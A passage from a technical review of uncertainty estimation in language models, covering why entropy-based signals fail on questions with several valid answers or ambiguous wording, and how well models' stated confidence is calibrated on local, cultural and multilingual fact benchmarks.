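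−Σ tᵢ ln pᵢ = −Σ tᵢ ln tᵢ + Σ tᵢ ln(tᵢ/pᵢ)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match. Tomov and colleagues treat it as the epistemic uncertainty. Unlike the formula that compares several models with one another, this one can be used only in tests where researchers have the true distribution.

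The table works through some cases with two possible answers, A and B. All figures are in nats.

| Model's probabilities (A/B) | True probabilities (A/B) | Entropy of the model | Entropy of the truth | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 100/0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 95/5 | 100/0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 95/5 | 50/50 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The undecided model has the same entropy in the first two rows, although it lacks the answer in the first and matches the correct distribution exactly in the second. The 95/5 model's apparent confidence is justified if A is the only right answer. If both answers are equally valid, its divergence is 0.83, which is worse than the undecided model's in the first row.

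### Why entropy works when one answer is right

When a question has a single right answer, the true answer distribution has zero entropy and the divergence is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Tomov and colleagues prove two results that relate this divergence to the model's entropy.

High entropy guarantees a sizeable error because a spread-out prediction cannot put much probability on any one answer, including the right one. With two possible answers, an entropy of at least 0.50 nats means that neither has a probability above 0.8, so the divergence is at least −ln 0.8, or 0.22, whichever is right.

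Low entropy makes a small error likely but not certain. An entropy below about 0.20 means that one answer has a probability of at least 0.95. If that answer is right, the divergence is at most 0.05, and if it is wrong, the divergence is at least 3.0. Errors that large cannot be common in a model whose average divergence is small. The share of low-entropy answers that are right is at least

1 − L / (m × q)

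where L is the average divergence over all questions, m is the smallest divergence a confident error can have (3.0 here) and q is the share of questions with low entropy. If L is 0.3 and q is 0.8, at least 87.5% of the low-entropy answers are right. If L is 2.4, the bound falls to zero. The result is therefore no help on questions that a model answers badly, and those are the questions where confident, consistent errors do the most harm.

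A similar argument applies to disagreement among several models, because their disagreement can never exceed the entropy of their averaged prediction. If the models disagree strongly, the averaged prediction has high entropy, and its error must be large.

### Why no score can separate the two parts

The proof for questions with several valid answers compares two cases for any given prediction over K answers. In the first, the true probabilities match the prediction, so the divergence is zero. In the second, the only right answer is the one with the lowest predicted probability. That probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least ln K. The prediction is the same in both cases, so any score computed from it is also the same.

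This applies to semantic entropy, to the number of different meanings among the samples, and to any curve that converts such a score into a confidence. Disagreement among models has the same problem. In the earlier coin example, one model is certain of heads and the other is certain of tails. They disagree completely, yet the average of their predictions is exactly right if the coin is fair.

The proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It assumes nothing about the truth, and some knowledge of it would help. Tomov and colleagues point out that if all answers were known to be about equally valid, entropy would be informative again, with low entropy now indicating an error. But a system seldom has advance information about how many answers are valid. The proof also concerns what can happen for a single prediction. Entropy and error may still be correlated over a real collection of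 questions, and only experiments can show how strongly. Finally, the proof covers only answer probabilities. A question that begins "Name one of" strongly suggests that several answers are valid, and the model's internal activations may provide further clues.

### Questions with estimated true distributions

Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known distribution of answers to measure divergence, so they started from two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA. MAQA (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) contains 2,042 clear questions with several answers each, such as who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. AmbigQA contains real search queries, many of which have more than one plausible reading. A GPT model reworded each question to ask for exactly one answer, for example changing "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" to "What is one essential component of the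 fire triangle?"

They then estimated each answer's true probability from the number of times it is stated in English Wikipedia. They divided Wikipedia into about 65 million short passages and retrieved those that contained both the answer and a keyword from the question. A passage can mention Steve Jobs and Apple without saying that he founded the company, so they used a language model to check whether each passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, a nearly even split with an entropy of 1.1 nats. For a princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or 67% and 33%. After they dropped questions with an answer that never turned up, 468 questions remained in the first set, called MAQA∗, and 2,553 in the second, called AmbigQA∗.

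The tests used three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version, and sampled 30 answers per question. They measured concordance, the probability that the question with the higher uncertainty score in a pair also has the larger divergence. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range over the six models, except in the last row, which compares the three base models with each other and the three post-trained models with each other.

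| Signal | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe of internal activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

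Iterative prompting was designed for questions with several answers. It inserts a possible answer into the prompt and measures how much this changes the model's own answers, assuming that the inserted answer will not change the output of a model that has learned the subject. The method did no better than semantic entropy.

Tomov and colleagues call the results close to random, which is a fair description for MAQA∗. On AmbigQA∗, semantic entropy still had a concordance of about 0.66 for two of the base models, largely because many of those questions have one dominant answer. On both datasets, the signals performed worse as the entropy of the true answer distribution rose. When that distribution was most even, higher uncertainty scores went with smaller errors for many signals, reversing the expected relationship.

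The problem was worse in larger models. From the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the 27-billion-parameter version, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA∗. A small model's answers vary mostly because it has not learned a valid one, so the variation is still a useful sign of error. A large model has more often learned several of the valid answers, so its answers can vary even when they are correct.

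For most questions, the entropy of the post-trained models fell to zero even when several answers were valid. Their average divergence was also higher than that of the base models. This fits the earlier finding that post-training narrows the range of likely continuations.

### Is Wikipedia a fair standard?

Several checks support the counts. Two other large text collections gave similar distributions and almost the same results. Allowing for random error in the estimated probabilities made the signals look slightly worse, so treating the counts as exact does not explain the poor performance. The models' probabilities were also closer to the estimated truth for facts that Wikipedia mentions more often. In theory, an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the frequencies in its training text, so those are the frequencies it should learn. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody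 has shown real language models approach this limit.

A more basic objection is that an answer's frequency in text does not measure its validity. Suppose a model always answers "Elsa". It is always right, but its divergence from Wikipedia's split is about 0.9 if Anna gets 0.01, the minimum probability the researchers assign to missing answers. A second model answers "Elsa" 60% of the time, "Anna" 30% and "Olaf" 10%. Olaf is a snowman, so that answer is wrong, but the model's divergence is only 0.11. The first model is better for anyone who only wants the name of a princess.

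The experiment is therefore good evidence that the usual signals do not track how far a model departs from the frequencies in text, but weaker evidence that they fail to detect wrong answers. These two targets are the same on TriviaQA, where each question has only one valid answer, but they differ on the new sets, so part of the fall in concordance may come from the change of target. Matching a distribution makes more sense when the shares themselves are meaningful, such as the share of a population that holds each opinion.

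### Games of chance

For dice and similar games, the true probabilities are known exactly and don't need to be estimated. Toney and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts of this kind, such as a request to roll a six-sided die. They tried each prompt with and without an explicit cue about the probabilities, such as the word "fair". Every response was a possible outcome, but the token probabilities and entropies consistently differed from the theoretical values.

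For a fair die, each number should have a probability of one sixth, which gives an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79 nats. If a model instead gave the number 4 a probability of 0.9 and each other number 0.02, its entropy would be 0.49 nats and its divergence from the true distribution 1.49 nats. Checking only whether its answers were valid would not reveal this error, because all of them would be.

Divergence is a fair measure here because the request determines the correct distribution. A simulated die that lands on 4 nine times out of ten is wrong, but a request for a princess's name doesn't specify any particular mix of Elsa and Anna. The result also means that low entropy on a question with many valid answers doesn't necessarily come from missing knowledge, since a model can presumably state that each side of a die has a one-in-six chance and still not answer in those proportions. The study tested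 only ten prompts and two models, so it can't show how widely this holds.

### The same question in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* returns to the ordinary standard of counting any valid answer as correct. Its 539 question triplets, built from MAQA, keep the subject and the form of the answer similar while changing the source of uncertainty. One version of each question has a single right answer, one has several valid answers, and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. For example, a question with several valid answers asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. To illustrate the third version, the researchers replaced the Jammu region with "that region" in a question about an Indian language spoken there.

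GPT-5 drafted the questions, and graduate students checked all of them. The ambiguous versions were the hardest to write because GPT-5 tended to remove too much or too little information. The students had to edit 218 of the 592 ambiguous drafts, compared with 67 single-answer drafts and 48 drafts with several valid answers.

Five post-trained models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4.1, answered each question in one short sentence, and GPT-5 graded the answers. A response to an ambiguous question counted as correct only if it asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer. Three models never did this, and the best did it 3.5% of the time. Nearly every response to an ambiguous question was therefore graded as an error, and a good uncertainty signal should have marked it as uncertain.

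The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, averaged over the five models, for five of the 16 methods tested. The last two columns mix question types.

| Signal | One right answer | Several valid answers | One right answer + ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
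| Number of different meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

On average, every method did worse with either complication, but for opposite reasons. When a question has several valid answers, correct answers look uncertain. A model may give each of four equally good answers a probability of one quarter, whose negative natural logarithm is 1.39. A random guess among four possibilities gets the same score. Sampled answers also disagree in both cases, so measuring their agreement does not distinguish the two cases either.

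Uncertainty scores are too low for ambiguous questions. The models usually picked one reading and answered it consistently, with high token probabilities. They were less uncertain about these answers than about wrong answers to clear questions, so a system that checks only the most uncertain answers would miss many of these cases. This does not mean that removing a detail from a question made the models more certain than they were with the complete question.

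Some models differed widely from the average. With several valid answers, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's ratio fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for semantic entropy and from 0.764 to 0.076 for stated confidence. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's ratio for semantic entropy rose slightly, from 0.611 to 0.640. The researchers suggest that small models may know only one of the valid answers and repeat it, which is consistent with the effect of size in the Gemma models. GPT-4.1's ratio for stated confidence fell from 0.855 to 0.295, but its figures are less certain than those of the weaker models because it made only 28 errors on the single-answer questions and 44 on those with several valid answers.

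The sharp fall in stated confidence is harder to explain than the others. The model was shown its own answer and rated the chance that it was correct, so the existence of other valid answers should not have lowered the rating. Models may treat "correct" as meaning "the expected answer" and therefore give lower ratings to valid but less obvious answers.

Newer reasoning models have the same weakness. For GPT-5.4, the ratio for stated confidence was 0.625 on questions with one right answer, 0.475 on questions with several, and 0.577 when ambiguous questions were mixed in. For GPT-5.6, the ratios were 0.478, 0.209 and 0.387. Counting the different meanings among GPT-5.6's answers stopped working on questions with several valid answers, where its ratio of −0.029 was slightly worse than discarding answers at random. These tests covered only signals that need no token probabilities.

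### Asking for the complete list

Yang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about agreement. On general-knowledge questions, agreement had an average AUROC over five models of 0.81 when there was one answer and 0.79 when there were several. Stated confidence was much weaker, at 0.65 and 0.62. The average AUROC of token entropy fell more, from 0.75 to 0.68, across six open models, including three of those five.

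The likely reason is that these models had to list all the valid answers. A request for a complete list again has only one right answer, the whole list. A model that has learned both princesses' names can give both every time, so its answers will agree, while a model whose answers are guesses will produce different lists. If the prompt asks for only one name, the first model's answer may vary between the two. Tomov and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't cover writing out all the answers at once.

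Asking for the whole list helps less when uncertainty is measured by token probabilities, because the model still has to put one of the names first. Yang and colleagues found that the probability of the top token fell as the number of valid answers grew, but the combined probability of the top five tokens stayed about the same. On mathematics and common-sense questions, where the models reasoned before answering, the study found that token probabilities were high for the first item and higher for later ones. Some models' probabilities averaged above 0.9, which made it hard to distinguish right items from wrong ones.

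Listing works best when the set of answers is short and closed. It would not help with a request for advice, because nobody could list every acceptable reply. Mixing question types can also lower the AUROC of agreement. For GPT-4, it was 0.79 on general-knowledge questions with one answer and 0.77 on those with several, but 0.71 on the two together, though the average over all five models hardly changed.

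Ambiguity weakened the uncertainty signal only slightly in this study. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC of the top token's probability was 0.79 on AmbigQA's single-answer questions and 0.77 on its ambiguous ones. The drop was larger on MAQA's general-knowledge questions, from 0.82 for those with one answer to 0.70 for those with several. As in *Why Don't You Know?*, the model mostly chose one reading of an ambiguous question. The results differ largely because of the grading, since an answer to any accepted reading could count as correct here, whereas the triplets required a request for clarification. Whether a signal fails on ambiguous questions therefore depends partly on how the evaluator wants the model to respond to them.

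### Attempts to separate the sources of uncertainty

Answer probabilities are not enough, so several researchers have looked for additional information. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) looked for it in the model's internal activations. In their example about a Swedish lake, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A small model may be uncertain about the next token in both cases. To tell these cases apart without an answer key, the researchers used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. Where the larger model was confident and the smaller one was not, they attributed the smaller model's uncertainty to missing knowledge.

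They then trained a linear classifier to predict the larger model's confidence from the smaller model's internal activations. For LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion parameters, the classifier's AUROC was 0.93 on new Wikipedia articles. A threshold on the small model's own entropy scored only 0.54, because the test was limited to tokens with similar entropy. A classifier trained on Wikipedia for the 7- and 30-billion-parameter pair had an AUROC of 0.82 on code and 0.88 on a question-and-answer forum.

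These results show that activations can contain information that entropy lacks about the kind of uncertainty. They are not directly comparable with the weak probe results of Tomov and colleagues. Ahdritz and colleagues left out intermediate cases and asked only whether the larger model was nearly certain or about as uncertain as the smaller one. The probes tested by Tomov and colleagues had to rank questions by the exact size of the model's divergence, and most of those questions had several valid answers. The larger model is also an imperfect stand-in because, as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge, it has gaps in its knowledge.

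Another approach is to give the error detector information about which questions are ambiguous. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained one small network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones. A label, or a predicted probability that the question is ambiguous, determines how much weight each network gets. The table gives rejection ratios for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The ambiguity labels came from people for AmbigQA and from a language model for TriviaQA.

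| Questions | Signal | No ambiguity information | Dataset's label | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA | All six signals | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA | Iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| TriviaQA | All six signals | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Ambiguity information helps in the table, but the reason is unclear. The ambiguity predictor reached an AUROC of only 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA for this model, yet its predictions often helped more than the labels they were meant to reproduce. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. That can hardly explain the row for iterative prompting, where the labels did not help and the predictions nearly tripled the ratio. The predictor was trained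 on uncertainty signals from the same answers, so its output probably also contains information about errors that has little to do with ambiguity. Once the detector had all six signals, the predictions added less than 0.02. The researchers also used the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions to choose their settings and compute the final scores, which they say may make the results optimistic.

Entropy can help identify ambiguous items in some tasks. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, computed a model's probability for each point on a rating scale and found that the entropy of these probabilities tended to separate ambiguous items from easier ones. However, high entropy alone does not show that an item is ambiguous, because an unambiguous item can also have high entropy if it is hard.

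The content of the answers may reveal more than their frequency. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question. When answers conflicted, a second model read them and attributed the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or both. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the first model sometimes gave Robert Borden, with the note that he served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, with the note that he took over in July. These answers agree on the facts and differ only because "in 1920" is ambiguous, which entropy over the two names would not show.

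There were no reliable labels to check the diagnoses against, so Nan and colleagues clarified the questions and measured how much the uncertainty fell. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on AmbigQA, it fell by 37% where the diagnosis was ambiguity, 28% where it was both ambiguity and a knowledge gap, and 24% where it was a knowledge gap alone. For GPT-3.5, it fell by 42%, 32% and 30% respectively. The order was the same when the Llama model diagnosed its own answers, although the differences were smaller.

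We would expect this order if the diagnoses were informative, but the gaps are modest. Uncertainty may have fallen in all three groups because clarification can also supply some of the missing knowledge. Selection probably contributed too. The questions were chosen because ten answers happened to disagree strongly, and ten new answers would tend to disagree less even without clarification.

Nan and colleagues also had the second model name the missing fact or concept, then added a short passage about it from a web search. On the physics questions where GPT-4o had been uncertain, its accuracy rose from 30% to 72%. The baseline was the same questions without added text, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the diagnosis and how much from having any relevant passage.

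The three diagnoses also leave out the case of the two princesses, in which a clear question has several valid answers. Such a question is neither ambiguous nor evidence of a knowledge gap, so a second model that must choose between those causes will misclassify it. A fourth category would be easy to add, but testing it would require questions for which researchers know all the valid answers and which of them the first model has learned.

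## Tests on local and cultural facts

Almost everyone in South Korea knows who appears on the 50,000-won note, but text in other languages probably mentions it much less often. Questions about such facts have an answer key, unlike questions about cultural values, so researchers can test calibration in the usual way. In the main tests, models stated high confidence in their answers about local facts, but those answers were often wrong. This may be because the training text contains little about the subject, the model handles the language of the question badly, or the questions are unusually hard.

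### Stated confidence on questions from local sources

The broadest test is *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,064 questions in English, Chinese, Portuguese, Thai, Russian, Korean, French, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian and Spanish. Native speakers wrote the questions from sources such as encyclopedias, government sites, dictionaries and regional forums. The questions cover history, beliefs, customs, expressions and cultural products, and each has one short answer that does not change over time.

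Twenty-one models answered every question five times in its original language. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers against the key, and human annotators agreed with 98% of the 600 verdicts they checked. Gemini was also the most accurate model, with 67.9% of its answers correct. GPT-5.5 came second with 55.1%, and the weakest models scored 24.9%.

In the calibration test, models gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time even when they stated more than 90% confidence. The table lists the expected calibration error (ECE) of five models beside their accuracy in the main test.

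| Model | Correct in main test | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.5% | 0.341 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 0.391 |
| Doubao 2.0 Lite | 38.3% | 0.568 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.0% | 0.589 |
| Qwen3-Next | 24.9% | 0.682 |

Chen and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as the only model with reasonable calibration, but its average gap of 34 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large. Overconfidence alone cannot explain Gemini's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.391 if its accuracy was 67.9%, as in the main test, because its average confidence could then exceed its accuracy by at most 32.1 points. Its accuracy was probably lower in the calibration test, which used a different prompt.

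That prompt may also have raised the stated confidence. It described each model as "a multilingual cultural expert with encyclopedic knowledge", although it included a warning against overstating that knowledge. Stated confidence varies with the wording of the request, so a neutral prompt might have given smaller gaps.

### Abstentions and changing answers

Some models signaled uncertainty by declining to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer in 38.8% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 17.8%, while no other model exceeded 10.1%. Opus 4.7 was wrong in 21.7% of cases, the lowest share of any model. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 64.5% of the time, second to Gemini.

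Comparing the two Claude versions gives a rough idea of whether the abstentions replaced wrong answers. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, abstentions rose by 21.0 points, correct answers fell by 8.6 and wrong answers fell by 12.4. If both versions had learned the same facts, 59% of the extra abstentions replaced wrong answers. Abstaining at random would have given about 41%, the share of Opus 4.6's attempted answers that were wrong. The extra abstentions therefore replaced wrong answers more often than chance would, but they also replaced many correct ones.

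This trade-off is hard to see in the main score in *MSQA*, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, so a model loses points when it abstains. Opus 4.7 came seventh overall and scored 11.3 out of 100 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai, compared with 43.9 and 51.0 for Opus 4.6. Chen and colleagues treat these low scores as a sign of uneven cultural coverage, but frequent abstention in those languages is a more plausible explanation, because a newer version is unlikely to have lost most of its knowledge of two countries.

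Answers also changed from run to run. In a separate experiment, the researchers sampled up to 32 answers per question and compared the share of questions with at least one correct answer to the share answered correctly every time. The gap widened as the number of samples grew, a pattern they call "stochastic competence". Some widening is unavoidable. For example, a model with an even chance of answering a question correctly gets at least one of eight samples right 99.6% of the time and all eight right 0.4% of the time.

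The gap means that many answers were unstable, so agreement among samples might flag errors that stated confidence misses. The experiment scored only the best and worst answers, so it can't show how well agreement would work. Overall scores were much steadier than individual answers. In a check of 15 models, the standard deviation of a model's total score between runs averaged less than one point.

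### Korean models and larger general models

Training on more local text could improve both knowledge and calibration. *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) compared models from Korean developers with general multilingual models on 938 short questions about Korean history, entertainment, sport and other subjects. All the models had downloadable weights and at most 70 billion parameters. The researchers calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from the confidence each model stated on the questions it attempted.

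| Model | Correct | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED 14B (Korean) | 31.6% | 0.615 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.3% | 0.700 | 98% |
| Kanana 1.5 8B (Korean) | 27.7% | 0.641 | 92% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (Korean) | 17.2% | 0.684 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.6% | 0.714 | 87% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10.5% | 0.819 | 93% |

The last column is the sum of ECE and the accuracy on attempted questions. The calculation assumes overconfidence at every confidence level, which fits the finding that most stated confidences were close to 100%.

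HCX SEED 14B answered twice as many questions correctly as Llama 3.1 70B, a model five times its size. On the English SimpleQA questions, Llama ranked first among the largest models of each family, and HCX SEED ranked eighth. Ko and colleagues conclude that the mix of training text may matter more than size, though developers rarely publish that mix. Korean models did not always do better than others. EXAONE did worse than the slightly smaller Gemma model, and VARCO 8B, a Korean adaptation of a Llama model, got 5.3% right, the same as Llama 3.1 8B.

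Ko and colleagues also report that models with more Korean knowledge were better calibrated. The table suggests this was almost entirely because they were right more often. HCX SEED got two thirds of its attempted answers wrong, yet its average confidence was about eight points higher than Llama's. Its users would get more correct answers than Llama's users, but no clearer warning about the wrong ones.

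Letting models reason before answering sometimes lowered their confidence. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 5.3% to 8.1%, and its implied average confidence fell from 95% to 85%. But EXAONE 32B's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.684 to 0.774, so reasoning does not reliably improve calibration.

### Does screening questions create overconfidence?

Both tests favour questions that are hard for existing models. KoSimpleQA includes only questions that at least one of four commercial models failed to answer correctly. For MSQA, the researchers gave each question five times to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao. If more than three runs were correct, reviewers checked the question again and could revise it, replace it or change its difficulty level. The 21 models in the main test included other versions from the same three families.

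Screening can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If screening removes 600 of the correctly answered questions and none of the others, 200 right and 200 wrong answers remain. Accuracy drops to 50% while confidence stays at 80%, so ECE rises from zero to 0.30.

Screening is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Qwen3-Next's results in MSQA imply an average confidence of about 93% and an accuracy of about 25%. If the model had been calibrated on the original questions, screening could have produced these figures only by removing more than 97% of the questions it could answer and none of those it couldn't. The actual rules were much looser and left a set on which Gemini was right two thirds of the time. Screening therefore exaggerates overconfidence by an unknown amount, but most of these models were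 probably overconfident on the original questions too.

The size of the ECE is also weak evidence that models are especially overconfident about cultural facts. Chhikara measured an ECE of 0.45 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a general English test. SimpleQA also replaced questions that four OpenAI models consistently answered correctly. To find out whether models are especially overconfident about local facts, researchers would need to compare local and general questions that went through the same selection, or none.

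University entrance exams are closer to an unscreened test, because examiners write them for students. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models on 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five Brazilian exams and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The models averaged 81.3% correct. Accuracy fell steadily as stated confidence fell, and was above 90% at the two highest confidence levels. On MSQA, by contrast, accuracy was often below 50% when confidence was above 90%.

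High accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be. A model that was right 81% of the time and always stated 90% confidence would have an ECE of only 0.09. The steady fall in accuracy is more informative, because a model that always stated the same confidence would not show it. So stated uncertainty helped identify errors on these exams.

It is less clear whether stated confidence would pick out errors about Brazil. More than half the questions were on science or mathematics, and accuracy was 62.7% in mathematics against 93.9% in subjects such as history and geography. A model could produce much of the reported pattern by stating less confidence on calculations. Godoy also warns that the exams, which date from 1981 onward, are public and may have been in the training text. The result is good evidence that stated confidence can still be useful on a Portuguese-language test with Brazilian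 content, but it doesn't cover the obscure local facts on which MSQA found the largest problems.

### Missing knowledge or the language of the question

A model may fail on a question in Yoruba about Nigeria because it has not learned the fact or because it handles Yoruba badly. To separate these causes, *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asks the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa. Native speakers of Nigerian languages wrote the questions, which cover official population and health statistics such as fertility rates. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models in the two languages whose scores differed most.

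| Language of the question | Nigeria | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.1% | 49.2% | 50.2% |
| Yoruba | 11.2% | 27.5% | 26.6% |

In English, the models scored about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the other two countries. Their scores on the Nigerian questions were 9 points lower in Yoruba than in English. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language. This is convincing for Nigeria, since even the best model got only 29% of the English questions right. But scores for the other countries fell by 22 to 24 points in Yoruba, and the number of correct answers fell by 44% to 47% in all three countries. The language effect looks small for Nigeria mainly because the models got few of those questions right in English.

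The researchers also let models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language. Accuracy on questions about Nigeria changed by less than two points, so writing the answer in Yoruba was not the main difficulty. The remaining gap between English and Yoruba more likely came from reading the question in Yoruba or recalling the fact when asked in Yoruba.

When Afolabi and colleagues extended the test to all 54 African countries, in English, their best model answered 96% of the culture questions and 98% of the politics questions correctly, but only 26% of the statistics questions. The Nigerian results depend on fewer separate facts than there are questions, because 81 of the 100 answers come from one survey report.

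Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, found that the local language can be the better route to local knowledge. They gave about 80 models two sets of multiple-choice questions, one specific to a culture and one not, in English and in each of 13 other languages. The two sets differ in difficulty, so comparing raw accuracy would be misleading. The researchers instead fitted a standard model from educational testing:

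P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of a question, which stays the same in every language, and θ is the model's ability on that set in that language. Subtracting the English θ from the local θ shows what the local language costs or gains.

On questions with no link to a culture, using the local language instead of English lowered the models' ability by 0.79 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance of a correct answer into 31%. The loss was much smaller on culture-specific questions, where models did better in Chinese and French than in English. For Telugu and Nepali, the loss was 1.22 on general questions and 0.27 on cultural ones. After subtracting the general loss, Zhang and colleagues found that the local language gave an advantage on cultural questions in 98% of model-language combinations.

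They infer that models can recall cultural knowledge more easily in the local language, but that their weaker command of the language often hides this advantage. Translation could explain part of the difference. The general questions were originally in English and the cultural ones in the local language, and models did relatively well on each set in its original language. Native speakers removed poor translations, but even a good translation can replace a familiar local term with an unfamiliar English one.

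Translating the other two benchmarks gave mixed results. In an MSQA experiment, translation into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5, and searching the web in the original language raised it to 25.9. Translating KoSimpleQA into English cut HCX SEED 14B's correct answers from 31.6% to 8.5% and raised its abstentions from 6.1% to 44.9%, but it raised Qwen 3 32B's correct answers from 10.5% to 14.5%. The better language therefore depends on what the model learned in each, and a wrong answer in one language is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the fact.

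### Calibration when only the language changes

These comparisons of language and knowledge measured accuracy. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* tested how language affects confidence, using 1,000 translated exam questions that need no cultural knowledge. The study covered 23 open models in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. English was the best calibrated, although its lead over French was not statistically significant. Language still predicted calibration after the researchers controlled for accuracy, so lower accuracy does not fully explain the gap.

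The probabilities of the answer letters were the best calibrated signal on these questions, followed by agreement among ten answers, hedges such as "probably", and stated percentages. The order changed in a smaller test without answer options, where hedges had a lower ECE (0.490) than average token probability (0.537), though neither was well calibrated.

The study converted hedges into numbers using estimates from seven to ten native speakers of each language, who gave the range of probabilities a hedged answer conveyed. The average range was 34% to 60% in Japanese, 39% to 61% in English and 47% to 69% in Italian. GPT-5 mini wrote the hedges separately in each language, so some of the difference may come from the phrases rather than from how people read them. Either way, using the same conversion from words to percentages for every language would introduce errors. A system that chooses an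 answer by comparing confidence across languages would have a similar problem.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covered over 100 languages and eight model families. On translated exam questions in 15 languages, seven of the eight families were better calibrated in English than in the other languages on average. LLaMA3 had the largest gap, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.046 in English and 0.231 in the others. Qwen3, trained on text in 119 languages, had an ECE of 0.121 in English and 0.137 in the others.

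LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English but tended to be underconfident in other languages, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. Calibration was not always worse where accuracy was lower. LLaMA3's ECE was 0.082 in Yoruba, where it answered 27% of questions correctly, but 0.258 in German, where it answered 44% correctly.

Some of these figures look unreliable. LLaMA3 got 23% of the Chinese questions right, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests a problem with the prompt or answer format. Its reported ECE of 0.419 and AUROC of 0.51 should give a Brier score of about 0.35, but the reported score is 0.20. Leaving out Chinese lowers the average ECE for languages other than English only slightly, to about 0.22.

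Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes text through many layers, and normally only the last one produces token probabilities. The researchers also applied the output step to earlier layers and measured the probability of the model's final answer at each layer. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best in the late-middle layers, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3, and then worsened.

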